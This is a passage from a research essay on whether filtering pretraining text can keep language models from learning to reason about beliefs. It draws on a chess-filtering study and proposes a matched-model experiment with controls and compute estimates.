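Text about thoughts and wishes is harder to filter out than text about biology because it has no distinctive vocabulary. A blocklist with "think", "know" and "want" would catch most novels, news reports and forum posts. It would still miss a sentence such as "Sean goes to get the book from the box", which has no word for a mental state but shows how a belief leads to an action. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem in medicine, where text can improve a capability without containing the knowledge the filter is designed to detect. They recall that GPT-2 learned some French from fragments in English documents.

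O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Reasoning about beliefs is a skill, and most text about people involves it a little, so it fits neither description well. The components that Steele and colleagues found in base models handle paintings, past events and hypothetical situations as well as beliefs, so a model could learn much of what it needs to reason about beliefs from text that mentions none.

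An equation from the chess study shows why this matters. If a filter leaves a fraction f of a skill's examples, then at the same background loss it multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by

(f + τ) / (1 + τ),

where τ is what the rest of the data teaches, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. For the best chess models τ was about 0.015. A filter that left 3% of the examples would then cut the odds to about 4% of their normal value. If τ were 1 for beliefs (an invented figure), so that the rest of human writing taught as much as the belief stories themselves, the same filter would cut the odds only by about half.

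Nobody has measured τ for beliefs. Marosi and Antal found that the equation needed adjusting for most skills other than escaping check and naming capitals. They also found that τ fell as chess models improved, so a filter could limit a stronger model more. But a filter for beliefs would have to remove a wide range of related text. In chess, removing other positions in which a move could expose the king reduced τ by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% for positions removed at random.

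Filtering also protects less when the prompt supplies the missing information. The biology models could still use dangerous facts included in their prompts. An assistant learns about its user from every message, and its post-training data consists largely of people explaining what they want. A developer who filtered the pretraining text and then trained the model on ordinary conversations would restore some of the removed material.

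### Pretraining with and without mental states

The most informative experiment would combine the proposals of Kouwenhoven and colleagues and Hu and colleagues by removing both standard false belief stories and mental-state words from the pretraining text. Researchers would train matched models with and without this material, then test each before and after tuning. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would give four scores:

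| Pretraining text | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A | B |
| Without belief stories and mental-state words | C | D |

The difference A − C measures what the removed text contributes during pretraining. B − A and D − C measure what tuning adds to each model. If tuning supplies the ability, A and C should both be low and B and D both high. If pretraining supplies it through the removed text, A should be high and C low, and tuning should do little to close the gap. If C is nearly as high as A, the rest of human writing is enough to produce the ability, and preventing it by filtering looks very difficult. If scores reflect verbal patterns, the bias from "thinks" should shrink or disappear in the filtered model, while the model's sensitivity to what Sean saw should hardly change.

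A third model should have the same amount of text removed at random from its training data, to show whether any fall in scores comes from the missing content or from having less data. The researchers should compare models at the same background loss and leave instructions out of pretraining. They should also tune each model twice, once on ordinary data and once on data without mental-state content. Otherwise, D might only show that tuning had restored what the filter removed. Testing the models on author traits and on people's choices in games would show whether the filter had affected human modelling more widely.

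A control from the chess study would also help. Marosi and Antal trained their models on either the real rule for escaping check or a scrambled rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so their earlier training must have taught them something about the real rule. For beliefs, the scrambled rule could be that people look in the old place if they saw the object move and in the new place if they did not. If a filtered model learned the true rule much faster than the scrambled one, it would have kept part of the ability, even if it had scored at chance before this training.

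The computation required is a serious obstacle. OLMo 2 7B averaged only 57% at the end of pretraining, so filtering its training data could lower the score only a little. The experiment therefore probably needs models with at least 13 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens of text. Training one such model takes roughly 14 to 17 times as much computation as training one of O'Brien and colleagues' biology models, and the design needs at least three.
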